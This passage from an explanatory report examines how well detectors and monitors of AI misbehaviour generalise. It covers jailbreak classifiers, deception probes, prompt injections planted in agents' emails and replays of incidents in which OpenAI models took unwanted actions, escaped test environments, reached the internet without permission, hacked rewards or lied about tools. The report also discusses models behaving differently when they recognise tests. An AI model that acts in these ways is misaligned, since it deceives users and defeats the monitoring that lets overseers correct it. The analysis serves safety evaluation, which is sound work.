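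Young suspects that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard fell so far because of overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly with some of the test prompts in the training data, but says he can't prove it. There are also good reasons to think that the new prompts were harder. Most of the public prompts are open requests for something harmful, while the new ones place the request in a plausible professional setting. Young acknowledges that their authorship may have favoured styles of attack he expected to work. One printed example is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). Many people would consider that a reasonable question, so a detector that doesn't flag it hasn't obviously failed.

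Harder prompts should lower every detector's score, so they do not obviously explain why Qwen3Guard fell below a model that it had beaten by 30 points. Overfitting could explain it, but so could a difference in how readily the detectors flag prompts. Llama Guard 3 1B, a smaller version of Meta's classifier, had the highest accuracy on the new prompts, at 51.0%, but it also wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless prompts in the whole test, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. Because 93% of the new prompts are harmful, flagging more of them tends to raise accuracy, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 93%. To compare the models properly, Young would have had to set their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate.

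The experiment by Mo and colleagues is better evidence of overfitting, because their fine-tuned Qwen3Guard did far worse on the two sources they left out of training. Young did not write those prompts, so his taste in attacks can't be the cause. Qwen3Guard seems to adapt closely to the kind of prompts it has seen, which would be enough to produce a large fall even without copied test items.

The most likely explanation is a mixture of narrow learning and harder prompts, in unknown proportions. A fairer test would use new prompts written in the same styles as the public ones, so that only their novelty differed. If Qwen3Guard's score still fell by 50 points, harder prompts would no longer be a good explanation. The cause matters less to a company choosing a filter today, since a 91% score on public prompts poorly predicted performance on these new ones. The detector's developers do need to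 know the cause, because they would need a new test if test items had been copied into the training data, but a better detector if it had failed on unfamiliar styles of attack.

### Replaying past incidents

Developers who build a monitor after an incident want to know whether it would have caught the incident. In a replay test, they either run the new monitor on the recorded events or recreate the situation and let the model act again. They deliberately test the monitor on the failures that led to it.

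OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a replay of the second kind. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that can work alone for long periods. During this use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model further, and built a new monitor.

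To evaluate the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions" and that all the actions they missed were of low severity. The company then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

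The replay is some evidence that the known problems had become easier to catch, but much weaker evidence about recall in general. OpenAI does not give the number of environments, the number of misaligned actions or the share that the monitor caught. It also does not say whether it kept any of the incidents out of the design work, so the monitor may have done well on them because its developers had them in mind.

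The comparison with the old safeguards is also weak because OpenAI chose environments in which the model had already managed to do something unwanted. That selection gave the earlier safeguards a poor record on the test set. Almost any new monitor would look better on such a set, just as Dinan and colleagues' retrained classifier did on attacks that had fooled the original.

According to a footnote, the model might not repeat the same misaligned action in the replay, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. If the monitor flags nothing, the model may therefore have behaved well this time, leaving nothing to catch. The replay can also produce misbehaviour that did not occur in the original incident. This is useful because the developers could not have fitted the monitor to those exact actions, but they would need to report old and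 new actions separately for anyone to see how the monitor handles each.

A "low severity" rating also depends on who judges and how. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was permitted to stop on a shared system, but the command timed out before it ran and did no harm. A monitor that missed this command would also have missed it if it had worked, so judging severity by the result can make a monitor look better than it is.

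The weeks of use after the replay were closer to the conditions the monitor has to handle, because staff were giving the model new tasks that nobody had selected from past failures. But OpenAI does not say how many sessions there were, and it relies partly on the monitor to find out whether anything went wrong, so the incident count could miss a type of failure that the monitor can't recognise. OpenAI had also trained the model to behave better, so a low incident count may be due more to the training than to the monitor.

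Replaying a fixed recording avoids the problem in the footnote, since the misbehaviour is certain to be in it. In October 2026, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and the expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, over 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, nothing in a recording can react. People could have intervened in those 30 hours, but the replay does not show whether they would have understood the alert and acted on it. The recording is also one incident, however many agents and actions it includes, and its parts resemble one another much as the members of an attack family do.

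Business Today also describes a live incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitor existed before the incident, so this single catch is better evidence of generalisation than a successful replay. It also tested the human response. The evidence is limited, though, because people hear about such incidents mainly when a monitor catches them.

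### What a replay is good for

Replay tests are still worth running because a miss is much more informative than a catch, which is expected. If a monitor misses a failure that its developers had already studied, they should not rely on it, because they will have fewer advantages against a real attacker or a misbehaving model.

Suppose a monitor that recognises a broad range of failures would catch a replayed incident 99% of the time, and one fitted narrowly to that incident would catch it 95% of the time. Under the ratio that Kaur uses for red teaming, a catch raises the odds that the monitor is the broad one by only about 4%, while a miss cuts them to a fifth of their previous value.

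This makes a replay a good regression test, which developers repeat after each change to check that what used to work still does. OpenAI's first version of the new safeguards was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tuned them to interrupt people less often. Each adjustment could make the monitor miss something it used to catch, and rerunning the old incidents is an easy way to check. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly describes the company's fixed tests of known failures as a way to follow progress and identify regressions on known issues. The same post acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour.

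Testing a detector on past incidents doesn't measure its false-positive rate, because the test set contains no ordinary work. A monitor that raised an alert every minute would pass every replay.

Catching an incident it was built from also doesn't show how the monitor would do on a different kind of failure, or on the same kind when a later model goes about it differently. The developers could get some evidence on other failures by building the monitor from half of their incidents and replaying the rest, as long as the two halves are not variations on one event. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's own account of the October system, lists tests on recorded incidents alongside audits of current internal traffic and red teaming. Unlike tests on recorded incidents, audits can find failures that nobody has recorded, and red teamers can look for ways past the current monitor.

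## Does a detector built on an earlier model work on a later one?

Suppose a detector for false claims of background work catches 90% of the cases in a clean holdout, and every case came from one model, Assistant A. If the developer replaces Assistant A with Assistant B, the 90% still describes only Assistant A. Assistant B may fail on different prompts, write in a different style, misbehave in a different way or work in a different setting.

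| What changes | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that succeed | Fails when a user insists that it made a promise last night | Resists that, but fails when the question comes at the end of a very long conversation |
| Style of responses | "Yes. I checked every hour." | "Availability: confirmed 06:10 (overnight monitoring)." |
| Kind of behaviour | Claims to have watched the catalogue | Makes up a shelf number for a book the library doesn't own |
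| Setting | Only chats about books | Can reserve books, and reserves one while telling the user that it can't |

Several of these usually change together in a new release, so a drop in recall is hard to trace to one cause.

Whether a detector works on a later model also depends on its type. A developer can run a text-reading detector on Assistant B's responses without changing the detector. A probe reads a model's activations, which don't have the same meaning in a new model, so the developer has to run the old transcripts through Assistant B and train a new probe on the resulting activations.

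### When different prompts succeed

Successful prompts change over time even without a new model. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. Their detector, trained only on the first month of data, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The miss rate is still low, but the test was fairly easy. It covered only reusable, hand-written jailbreaks that work in a single message, and the researchers assumed attackers were not trying to get past the detector.

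Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, kept the miss rate to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could recognise most of each week's new ones and learn from them. Piet and colleagues warn that the method fails on completely new attacks, which the detector would presumably label harmless and then learn to let through. For those attacks they built a separate detector, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it found some that the retrained detector had missed.

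A newer model may also accept much longer prompts than those in old records. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, accepts up to about a million tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports how well probes trained on short requests for help with cyberattacks detected such requests in very long prompts. The table also gives results for requests that another model had disguised.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
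|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The attention probe had no false positives on long prompts, but only because it flagged so few of them. It takes a weighted average over all the tokens, and a few harmful sentences can barely change an average over hundreds of thousands. The redesigned probe averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training the original probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. Another design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

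The redesign solved the length problem but made almost no difference on disguised requests. Google DeepMind monitored the same model throughout, so the change in prompts alone caused these failures.

### When a detector recognises the author

A detector can learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of whether the response is harmful. Suppose the harmful examples come from Assistant A, which has failed often, and the harmless ones come from Assistant B, which rarely fails. Suppose also that Assistant A always opens with a greeting and Assistant B never does. The table shows how a detector that looks only for the greeting would perform.

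| Type of response | Number in the data | Share the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from Assistant A | 1,000 | 100% |
| Harmless, from Assistant A | 0 | 100% |
| Harmful, from Assistant B | 0 | 0% |
| Harmless, from Assistant B | 1,000 | 0% |

A random holdout from this data contains only the first and last types of response, so the detector scores perfectly on it. But its recall on Assistant B, the model the developer wants to monitor, is zero.

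Differences between models' responses are usually subtle, such as typical length or a frequently used phrase, but a classifier can combine many of them to recognise which model wrote a response. This shortcut can work even when each model wrote both harmful and harmless responses. If Assistant A wrote 90% of the harmful responses and 10% of the harmless ones, a detector that only recognised the author would be right 90% of the time. Authorship stops being useful only when harmful responses make up the same share of each model's examples. To check for the shortcut, the developer can test the detector on harmful and harmless responses from a single model, where recognising the author can't help.

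A change in wording can make a detector fail even when the same model wrote all the text. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs of honest and deceptive examples failed after trivial changes. Adding examples in four writing styles made the probes work on styles they had not seen. But the probes were detecting whether the model had been told to deceive, even when its answer was correct. Red-teaming records often contain such instructions, so a detector trained on these records could also learn to detect the instructions.

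*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Training data, the choice of layer and the method of combining tokens mattered much less.

### When the model did not write its training examples

Off-policy data can cause problems even when every author wrote both harmful and harmless examples. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) tested this with simple probes that detect lies. Each example in its main dataset, DolusChat, gives an assistant sensitive facts and a user's question, followed by a truthful response and a deceptive one, written by people or leading commercial models. For comparison, the researchers had Llama models write their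 own pairs, and they succeeded for about 90% of the prompts.

Probes trained on the original responses raised many more false alarms on the Llama models' own responses. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe set to high recall flagged more than half of the truthful responses.

On-policy training data is not always better, though. The lowest false-positive rates came from probes trained and tested on the original responses, which were shorter and followed instructions more reliably. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on its own responses did badly on the original ones. How closely the training examples resemble the text the detector will be used on seems to matter more than where they came from.

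A mismatch can also do more damage for some models than for others. The researchers trained other probes on MASK, the honesty test with role-play scenarios, and applied them to DolusChat. These probes transferred reasonably well for Llama models, but for Qwen models their false-positive rate exceeded 30% at 90% recall. Probes trained on DolusChat had false-positive rates below 3% at the same recall for all models with more than a billion parameters. Old data that produced a good probe for one model may therefore produce a poor one for its successor.

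### When the behaviour itself changes

Records of one kind of deception may help little in detecting another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the best single probe for all kinds of deception scored 3.2 percentage points above a baseline on a common measure of ranking, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised the gain to 10.8 points. The 10.8-point gain is an upper limit, because the researchers matched probes to kinds of deception after seeing the results. In experiments on synthetic data where they knew the kind in advance, matched probes still often beat the baseline.

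Even the same kind of lie may be harder to detect when nobody has asked for it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on lies that Llama models told when instructed to and on lies they told without instruction. The probes almost always scored an instructed lie above the truthful response to the same question, but they did little better than chance on spontaneous lies.

However, the sample of spontaneous lies was small, and some of its labels look wrong. In one example, a religious leader asks a logistics assistant how safe his donation shipments are, and the assistant has information that explosives got through undetected. Both responses tell him about the explosives, but one is labelled "deceptive". We shouldn't expect any detector to tell them apart, so bad labels may explain part of the poor result.

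Testers usually have to provoke the failures they record in red-teaming data. A detector might therefore catch nearly all of a later model's provoked lies in a holdout but miss many of the lies that model tells in ordinary use.

### From chat to tools

In a chat, a refusal usually means nothing harmful happened. But *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found, in tests of openly available models, that a model with tools can refuse in its written reply and still take the harmful action. A grader built from chat records could mark such a response as safe because of the refusal.

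*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that how often a model refuses in text is a poor guide to how safely it acts. Instructions that stressed safety narrowed the gap between words and actions for every model tested. On the study's scale, the gap fell from 0.25 to 0.03 for Gemma but was still 0.39 for Qwen.

A change in how often a model uses its tools can be mistaken for a change in safety. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), six models acted safely in between 21% and 80% of cases under neutral instructions. Claude had the highest rate, but it made no tool call in 74% of its cases. Among cases with at least one tool call, the six models' rates ranged from only 11% to 24%. A later model that used tools more readily could therefore look much less safe, even if it chose its actions no worse than the earlier model did.

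An agent's action can also be harmful only because of who asked for it. An email that an agent reads may contain a planted instruction to transfer money, worded like an ordinary request from the user. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B on two sets of agent tasks. Llama-Guard flagged 85% of violations in a hand-picked set of tool calls, but only 54% of planted instructions from AgentDojo, a public test of agent security. False-positive rates were similar, at 9% and 10%.

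These figures don't measure the loss from moving between chat and tools, because both sets concern tools. The 54% is also only 19 of the 35 planted instructions in the AgentDojo set, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 70%. The classifier received each instruction without the email or web page around it. Ray attributes the low score partly to the classifier's categories of harmful content, which cover only some violations of an agent's rules.

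Another of his experiments shows that a detector needs the context and has to be able to use it. He made 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and wording, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from material that a tool had returned. A detector that reads only the action can't distinguish the cases in a pair. Given the context, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and rated both cases equally in the other 108.

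Records of agent activity differ from chats in format as well. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on ATBench, a set of long records of agents' actions. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 7.3, which implies recall of about 4% unless most of its flags were wrong. A detector designed for one kind of agent record can also fail on another. PolicyGuard-4B, trained to find policy violations, scored 87.6 on a test of that task and 7.1 on ATBench.

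The researchers tried to close the gap by converting old chat data. They used a language model to turn each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets into a longer conversation, a record of one agent's actions, and a record of several agents working together. They trained a small classifier on the originals and the new versions. Its F1 on ATBench rose from 9.8 to 66.4, while its scores on ordinary prompts and responses barely changed. Training on the converted cases in the usual way accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Most of the rest came from also training the classifier to represent different versions of the same case similarly.

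The improvement to an F1 of 66.4 is hard to interpret, because a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 on a test set that is half unsafe. Precision and recall would show whether the classifier had learned to separate safe records from unsafe ones or mainly to flag more records. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the classifier can handle new areas of harm, because their method presents known cases in new formats.

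### Where detectors transfer well

The best evidence for reusing old data comes from FAR.AI, which also ran the DolusChat experiments. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, covering different topics and formats. Most of the models they tested had written none of the transcripts. They ran the transcripts through each model, trained probes on its activations, and tested the probes on that model's own work as an agent.

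The agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The best probe scored a step taken after the sabotage began higher than an innocent step 98.7% of the time in one set of environments, SHADE-Arena, and 98.0% of the time in another, BashArena. The best text-reading monitors that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning did so 97.7% and 97.6% of the time.

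Several choices may explain why these probes transferred better than the earlier ones. The researchers defined the target broadly, as a statement the model believes to be false. For nearly all the training data, they used statements that contradicted something earlier in the transcript, such as the result of a tool call. Such labels depend only on the transcript, so they should stay correct for any model that can understand it. The researchers also balanced true and false examples and controlled for length. When a group contained on-policy responses, they added off-policy ones so the probe could not rely on authorship. The new probes also combined information from many layers and tokens, whereas the earlier ones read one token at one layer.

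It is unclear how much each choice contributed. Performance improved as the researchers used more of the data, but they drew equally from all 28 groups at every size. The experiment therefore shows the value of more examples. To show the value of variety, the researchers would also have had to test with fewer groups.

The probes also transferred to lies that a reader can't identify from the transcript alone. The researchers used two models with different hidden goals and had both deny having a goal that only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the lying and truthful transcripts had the same structure, but the probe still caught 94% of the lies, with a false-positive rate of 3%.

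Two features of the agent tests probably made detection easier than it would be in real use. First, the agents misbehaved because they were explicitly told to, so the tests don't measure how well the probes would catch sabotage that nobody had requested. Second, the probes added a question after each step and compared the scores for "yes" and "no". In BashArena, general questions caused false alarms in long runs, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked whether the agent had acted towards a hidden side task. A developer who doesn't know what form the misbehaviour will take can't ask such a specific question.

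A detector can also keep working when the later model is a modest revision of the earlier one. In the DolusChat experiments, the researchers trained Llama models further, then ran the new responses through the original model and applied the original probe to its activations. A probe retrained on the updated model's activations gave the same rate of undetected lies, within the margin of error. The further training deliberately kept each model close to its starting point, so this result doesn't show that the method would work with a completely new model.

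If the new model differs more from the earlier one, the developer can use it to regenerate the responses in the red-teaming data. If the new model still sometimes responds harmfully, this gives harmful and harmless examples from the same model. But a safer model will produce few harmful responses. If the developer tells it to misbehave to get more of them, the detector may learn to recognise the instruction, as in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*.

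### Behaviour that the earlier model never showed

Relabelling old records can correct mistakes in them, and regenerating them can update their style, but neither can supply examples of a failure nobody has seen. Anthropic's 2022 collection of attacks, for example, has no requests for harmful code, and relabelling it would not produce any examples of the test-gaming that later appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

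The size of the problem depends on how many of the later model's failures are of new kinds. Call that share *u*, and suppose the detector catches a share *r* of the familiar failures. Its recall on the later model must then lie between

(1 − *u*)*r* and (1 − *u*)*r* + *u*.

If *r* is 90% and *u* is 30%, recall could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. More examples of the old failures might raise *r*, but the range would still be 30 points wide. The holdout can't be used to estimate *u*, because all its failures came from the earlier model.

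A broad definition may catch some of the new failures, as the result with hidden goals suggests, but every definition leaves something out. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude statements that are misleading but true. If a later model left out inconvenient facts instead of telling outright lies, their probes might miss the change, and the measured rate of deception would fall. A definition broad enough to cover every misleading omission would be much harder to apply consistently and might flag many ordinary summaries.

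Someone therefore has to look for new failures in the later model, by red-teaming it again or by reading samples of its ordinary outputs. Even a few confirmed cases are useful. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from very few positive examples of each. With one to ten positive examples, the probes did better on average when trained with many negative examples than with an equal number. Adding variants of the positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many variants made the probes worse.

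## Can an earlier model's failures measure whether a later model is safer?

Developers often take the prompts that an earlier model failed on, run them on its successor, and treat the drop in the failure rate as progress. Some drop is almost guaranteed even without progress, because the prompts were selected for making the earlier model fail. The failure rates also depend on a detector, which may make different mistakes on the two models.

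### Why the later model looks better

Suppose a developer runs Assistant A once on each of 1,000 prompts. A fails half the time on 100 of them and 1% of the time on the other 900, so the developer can expect 50 failures on the hard prompts and nine on the rest, or 5.9% overall. The developer keeps the 59 prompts that A failed as a safety test for future models.

Assistant B is exactly as safe. It also fails half the time on 100 prompts and 1% of the time on 900, but its 100 hard prompts are different. The table shows the expected results when the developer runs both assistants on the 59 prompts.

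| Type of prompt | Prompts kept | Failures by A on a rerun | Failures by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for A | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Hard for B | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Easy for both | 8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total | 59 | 25.1 (42.5%) | 1.1 (1.8%) |

B appears to be about 23 times safer than A, although both fail on 5.9% of all the prompts.

A's failure rate fell from 100% to 42.5% on a second run, although A had not changed, because of regression to the mean. A had an even chance of passing each hard prompt, and the developer kept only those it happened to fail, so A passes about half of them when run again. A developer who compares B with A's original record will count this drop as an improvement in B. The developer can avoid this mistake by running A again and comparing B with the new result.

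Rerunning A still leaves a gap between 42.5% and 1.8%. That gap is selection bias, because the list contains 50 of A's hard prompts and only one of B's. If the developer had built the list from B's failures, A would have looked safer.

Selecting the prompts that A failed can even hide a decline in safety. Suppose B fails half the time on 200 prompts that are easy for A, and 1% of the time on the other 800. Its overall failure rate is then 10.8%, nearly twice A's, but it fails only 2.7% of the time on the selected prompts.

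The example is extreme because the two assistants share no hard prompts. Successive models from one company probably share many. If A and B shared half their hard prompts, B would fail on about 22% of the list, and if they shared all of them, B would fail on 42.5%, as A does. A developer who sees 22% can't tell whether B has fixed half of A's weaknesses or replaced that half with new ones.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of selection in tests of language understanding. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions, then tested all the models on the rest. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking changed depending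 on which model was used as the filter, and a model did much worse when the filter used the same underlying model.

Filtering also kept disproportionately many questions on which human labellers disagreed, so the comparisons depended heavily on the most doubtful labels. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in two sets of questions that people had written to fool particular models. These resemble red-teaming data more closely, but two sets are too few for a firm conclusion.

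A list of failures also leaves out whatever the earlier model did well. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that filtering can remove whole skills from a test because the filtering model has already mastered them. If Assistant A always refused to reveal other people's library loans, A's list of failures would contain no such requests, and B could start revealing loans and still pass every prompt on the list.

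### Comparing a set of failures with simulated use

OpenAI has tested how well one such set, its Challenging Prompts, predicts what happens after release. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) compares GPT-5.4 with earlier models on these past production failures, which OpenAI also uses to help decide on launches.

Williams and colleagues compared the set with a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove the last response from each, and have the new model write a replacement. They then search the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and use graders to count each known kind. Later, they use the same graders to check the forecasts against real traffic. Since nobody picks the conversations for their failures, the method avoids the selection problem in the A and B example.

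The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It left out business customers, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehaviour covered disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine mainly covered deception, such as lying about tools.

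The Challenging Prompts had results for nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over three launches, this gave 27 cases in which to predict whether a category would become more or less common. The production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

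Four of the 13 show how the methods differed. Production and simulation rates are per 100,000 turns.

| Category and launch | In production | In simulation | On Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |
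| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |

The sexual-content result shows the kind of mistake described in the A and B example. GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor on the old failures, but disallowed sexual content in real use rose by two-thirds. The simulation's prediction for sexual content was also wrong.

The simulation's 12-to-7 advantage is less reliable than it looks. Half of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model in the study produced extremist content on those prompts, so the set predicted no change at every launch, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation is right nine times out of ten and the Challenging Prompts seven, a difference that could easily be chance. Counting the ties is defensible, because a test that every model passes gives no warning when a problem grows.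 But the simulation's correct forecast of more extremism from GPT-5.4 rested on an increase from 0.8 to 1.3 flagged responses per 100,000 turns, which is one extra response in 200,000 turns.

Failure rates on the Challenging Prompts also tended to move together across categories. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate rose in all eight categories that had any failures, and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 it fell in all eight. In production, the rate fell in four of the eight at the first launch and rose in three at the second. Perhaps the set mostly measures how readily a model goes along with a difficult request, whatever the topic. If so, it would be some guide to a model's overall caution but little guide to which harms are becoming more common.

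### What went against the simulation

For GPT-5.4, simulation did not forecast the rate of misbehaviour more accurately overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66).

The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, again per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
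|---|---|---|---|
| Claims background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Lies about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricates facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple. Its forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, and it predicted a large fall in fabricated facts, but they rose. The score depends on how improbable each forecast made the observed count, so common behaviours affect it most. These two errors therefore outweighed the correct forecast about tools.

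The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. But this split selects categories by how much their rates turned out to change, so the assumption of no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for every category in the first group. Nobody knows before a launch which categories will be in that group.

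The simulation estimated GPT-5.4's production rate better than the Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues had to convert results on the prompts into production rates, using the relationship between them for earlier models. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), but they had corrected an error in the conversion after seeing the outcomes and do not treat the result as confirmatory.

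A developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set of forecasts, which the researchers registered on 6 March 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the new forecasts. The forecasts for the earlier launches were retrospective.

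The large errors may be fixable. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations, the rates still differed from those in real use, so the simulated set-up must have differed from the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the production set-up, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked from one model to the next caused less of the error than the difference in set-up.

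Even a perfect forecast would not show that the measured rates are accurate, because the same graders scored both the simulation and the real traffic. If they miss half of the fabricated facts in each, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. If asked for 17% of 2,340, for instance, it might enter the calculation in the browser tool and present the result as something it had looked up. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gaming of tests.

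A test made of GPT-5's known failures would have had no category for calculator hacking. The simulation could find it because GPT-5.1 wrote new responses to ordinary conversations, and an automated audit then looked for misbehaviour outside the known categories. Once an audit finds a new behaviour, the developer can define it, write a grading prompt and count the cases. Williams and colleagues ran this audit retrospectively and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

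It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period, so the audit passed the one test available. They call this limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common. They also already knew about it, an advantage that a developer auditing an unreleased model doesn't have.

The 21-fold error for GPT-5.4 shows how an audit could miss such a behaviour. In 200,000 simulated turns, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 gives three or four cases, whereas the real rate would give about 70. The study's plan assumed that an audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, an audit could have missed it because the copy of the browser tool was inaccurate.

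### Tests that models recognise, and agents

A later model can also score better on old prompts because it is better at recognising them as tests and behaves more carefully when it does, even if it treats real users no better. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations. This should be less of a problem for the Challenging Prompts, because they come from real conversations.

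Simulation is harder for agents, because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with Codex. They gave the imitating model aids such as the original record and a copy of the code from that time. When a GPT-5.4-based judge was shown a real and a simulated record, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without the aids.

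OpenAI has since used the method to compare newer agents. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for severe misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the models on simulated everyday tasks gives better evidence of a general improvement than comparing them on Sol's known failures, provided the detector works equally well on both.

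### The same test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on the public WildChat conversations, which users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last response in about 100,000 conversations and compared the results with production rates in 19 categories.

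The public conversations gave rough but useful estimates. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. Within each category, the models' ranking by predicted rate had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking by production rate, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking about as often as it did in production, even though the conversations were at least a year older than the model.

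In the main study, which used three of the models, estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates were correct about which would misbehave more often, where guessing would be correct in 50%.

The average error was about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, including false claims about completed work, than in the other categories. WildChat is a poor substitute for agents' work, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

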